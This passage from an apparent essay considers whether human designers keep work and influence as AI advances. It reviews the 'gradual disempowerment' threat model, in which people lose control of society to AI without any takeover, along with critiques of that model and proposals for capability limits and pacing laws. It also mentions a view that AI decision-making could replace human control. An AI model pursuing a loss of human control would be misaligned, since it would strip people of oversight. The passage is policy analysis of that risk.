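They add that a person who overrules a far superior machine is much more likely to worsen its choice than to improve it. The same person may still be useful at a higher level, by setting objectives, choosing tools or dealing with exceptions. In the engine tournaments that Krakowski et al. studied, people no longer chose the moves but still selected and tuned the programs. That is roughly the job the designer has in mind, but in chess it is probably not safe, because an AI can also tune engines and count how many games each version wins.

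A chess team has one agreed goal, which is to win, but people disagree about what a design should achieve. The hospital board, for example, has to weigh missed appointments against the wait for patients who phone. When people disagree about the goal, they want a say in the decision as well as a good result, so a competitor that cuts costs by leaving them out is not providing the same service.

Competition can reduce this difference. If a company judges its booking page only by sales, designing the page becomes much more like chess, with a clear measure of success, and there is less to argue about. Where people do still have a say, designers have little part in it.

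### Losing influence along with work

Keeping a say may itself depend on being needed. Kulveit and colleagues call the danger "gradual disempowerment". They argue that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power, roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't function without human work and thought.
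3. AI could remove the need for human work and thought.
4. Votes and purchases would then have less behind them, and institutions would drift away from what people want.
5. Drift in one institution would speed up drift in the others, until people could no longer reverse it.

In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, which most of them get by doing work that someone needs. States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation, and even a dictator needs police officers, who might refuse an order.

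Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with oil states, whose governments rely on oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies and used AI to run its police would have even less reason to listen.

They argue that the obvious remedy, for the state to tax AI and share out the money, would only move the problem. People would rely on the state for their income just as the state stopped relying on their taxes. If this is right, the two halves of a middle-ground future support each other. A society that let paid work disappear might not be able to keep people in charge.

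*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the most detailed criticism. It accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole will lose control. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may keep those wages low, and governments can tax the wages. If the AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want, the few dozen people who run the leading companies and states would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose power, and they would have strong reason to agree on a way to prevent it.

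The essay therefore predicts that either AI will be misaligned or power will be extremely concentrated among a few people. It estimates that well-aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than these outcomes. It also argues that people could use AI to help them respond to a gradual problem as it appeared, and that letting a well-aligned AI make decisions might be an improvement, because people can be selfish and incompetent.

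This is a strong reply to the claim about all of humanity, but it is much less comforting for designers, who are not among the few dozen. The argument about owners also depends on formal ownership continuing to give people real control. Britain's tax office, for example, collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't set the rates. However, British kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution rather than gradually, so the example also suggests that powerful people notice when they are losing and fight back.

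Ordinary people may fight back as well. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the problem but none that would restrain it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, striking screenwriters in the United States demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were, and that Europe, China and the United States will adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely.

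He is right that people will resist, but he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and the power looms stayed. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protests. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while employers still need the people who strike. Different rules in different countries help only if the more cautious countries can withstand competition from the rest.

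### Limits on how far AI may go

People could try to make a middle-ground future last even if it wouldn't last by itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that slowing AI down would probably be good if someone could do it elegantly, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. By the end of the year, several heads of AI companies had made their own proposals.

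Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

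Such a limit needs a unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Here N is the number of words in a text, and each p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would set a score that models may not go below.

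Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it a better programmer without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in ways the limit didn't cover.

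Limiting the compute used to train a model wouldn't work much better. Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. The deeper problem is that AI's abilities can't be measured on one scale. A limit on average ability would let a model become dangerously good at one thing, such as breaking into computers. Limiting every ability would be too strict, because it would ban even pocket calculators for their skill at arithmetic. Separate limits for the most dangerous skills look more workable, though somebody would have to choose the skills and test for them.

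Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes to control the pace instead of the level. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, Amodei calls for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

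The wait is short compared with the pace of progress, since 90 days is less than METR's 3.6-month doubling time for task length. A company that built one much stronger model a year would spend between a sixth and a quarter of its time waiting, and could keep working with its older models meanwhile. The wait might give evaluators time to find a serious fault, and it would prolong a middle state a little without making it permanent.

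Any of these limits would hold only if companies could check on one another and stood to lose more than they gained by breaking the rules. Each company might prefer that everyone obey, but each would gain most by being the only one to cheat. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for optimism about such problems because only a few companies and countries lead in AI, and they will deal with each other repeatedly. But that group may not stay small. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given model by two-thirds every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about an eightieth as many in 2030. Many more organisations could then afford to break the limit, including some in countries that had never agreed to it.

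Laws could give the limits more force than promises between companies could. Transformer's December article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals in the American Congress, none of which has become law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

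David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Large companies can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than small ones, and a rule that slows everyone down can help the leader stay ahead. The suspicion is reasonable, but the plan would also let the government block Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd thing to want if the company's only aim is to keep out competitors. How much the plan would hurt newcomers depends largely on details such as whether the rules apply only to the most powerful models, which few newcomers could afford to build.

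Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the state suggests a different objection, which is that a government gains a great deal of power over everyone else if it can decide who may train powerful AI and can use the permitted systems itself. A limit also deprives patients and others of the benefits of faster progress, and the loss grows with every year that the limit holds.

Even limits that worked perfectly might not protect designers' jobs. A rule about how far AI may exceed human ability still allows AI to exceed it, and Amodei's plan is about dangerous models, not employment. An AI that was moderately better than people at design, completely safe and very cheap would meet every requirement in these proposals. If people wanted to keep paid design work as well as control over AI, they would need other rules, such as reserving some jobs for humans, and would have to keep accepting the higher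 prices or worse designs that resulted.
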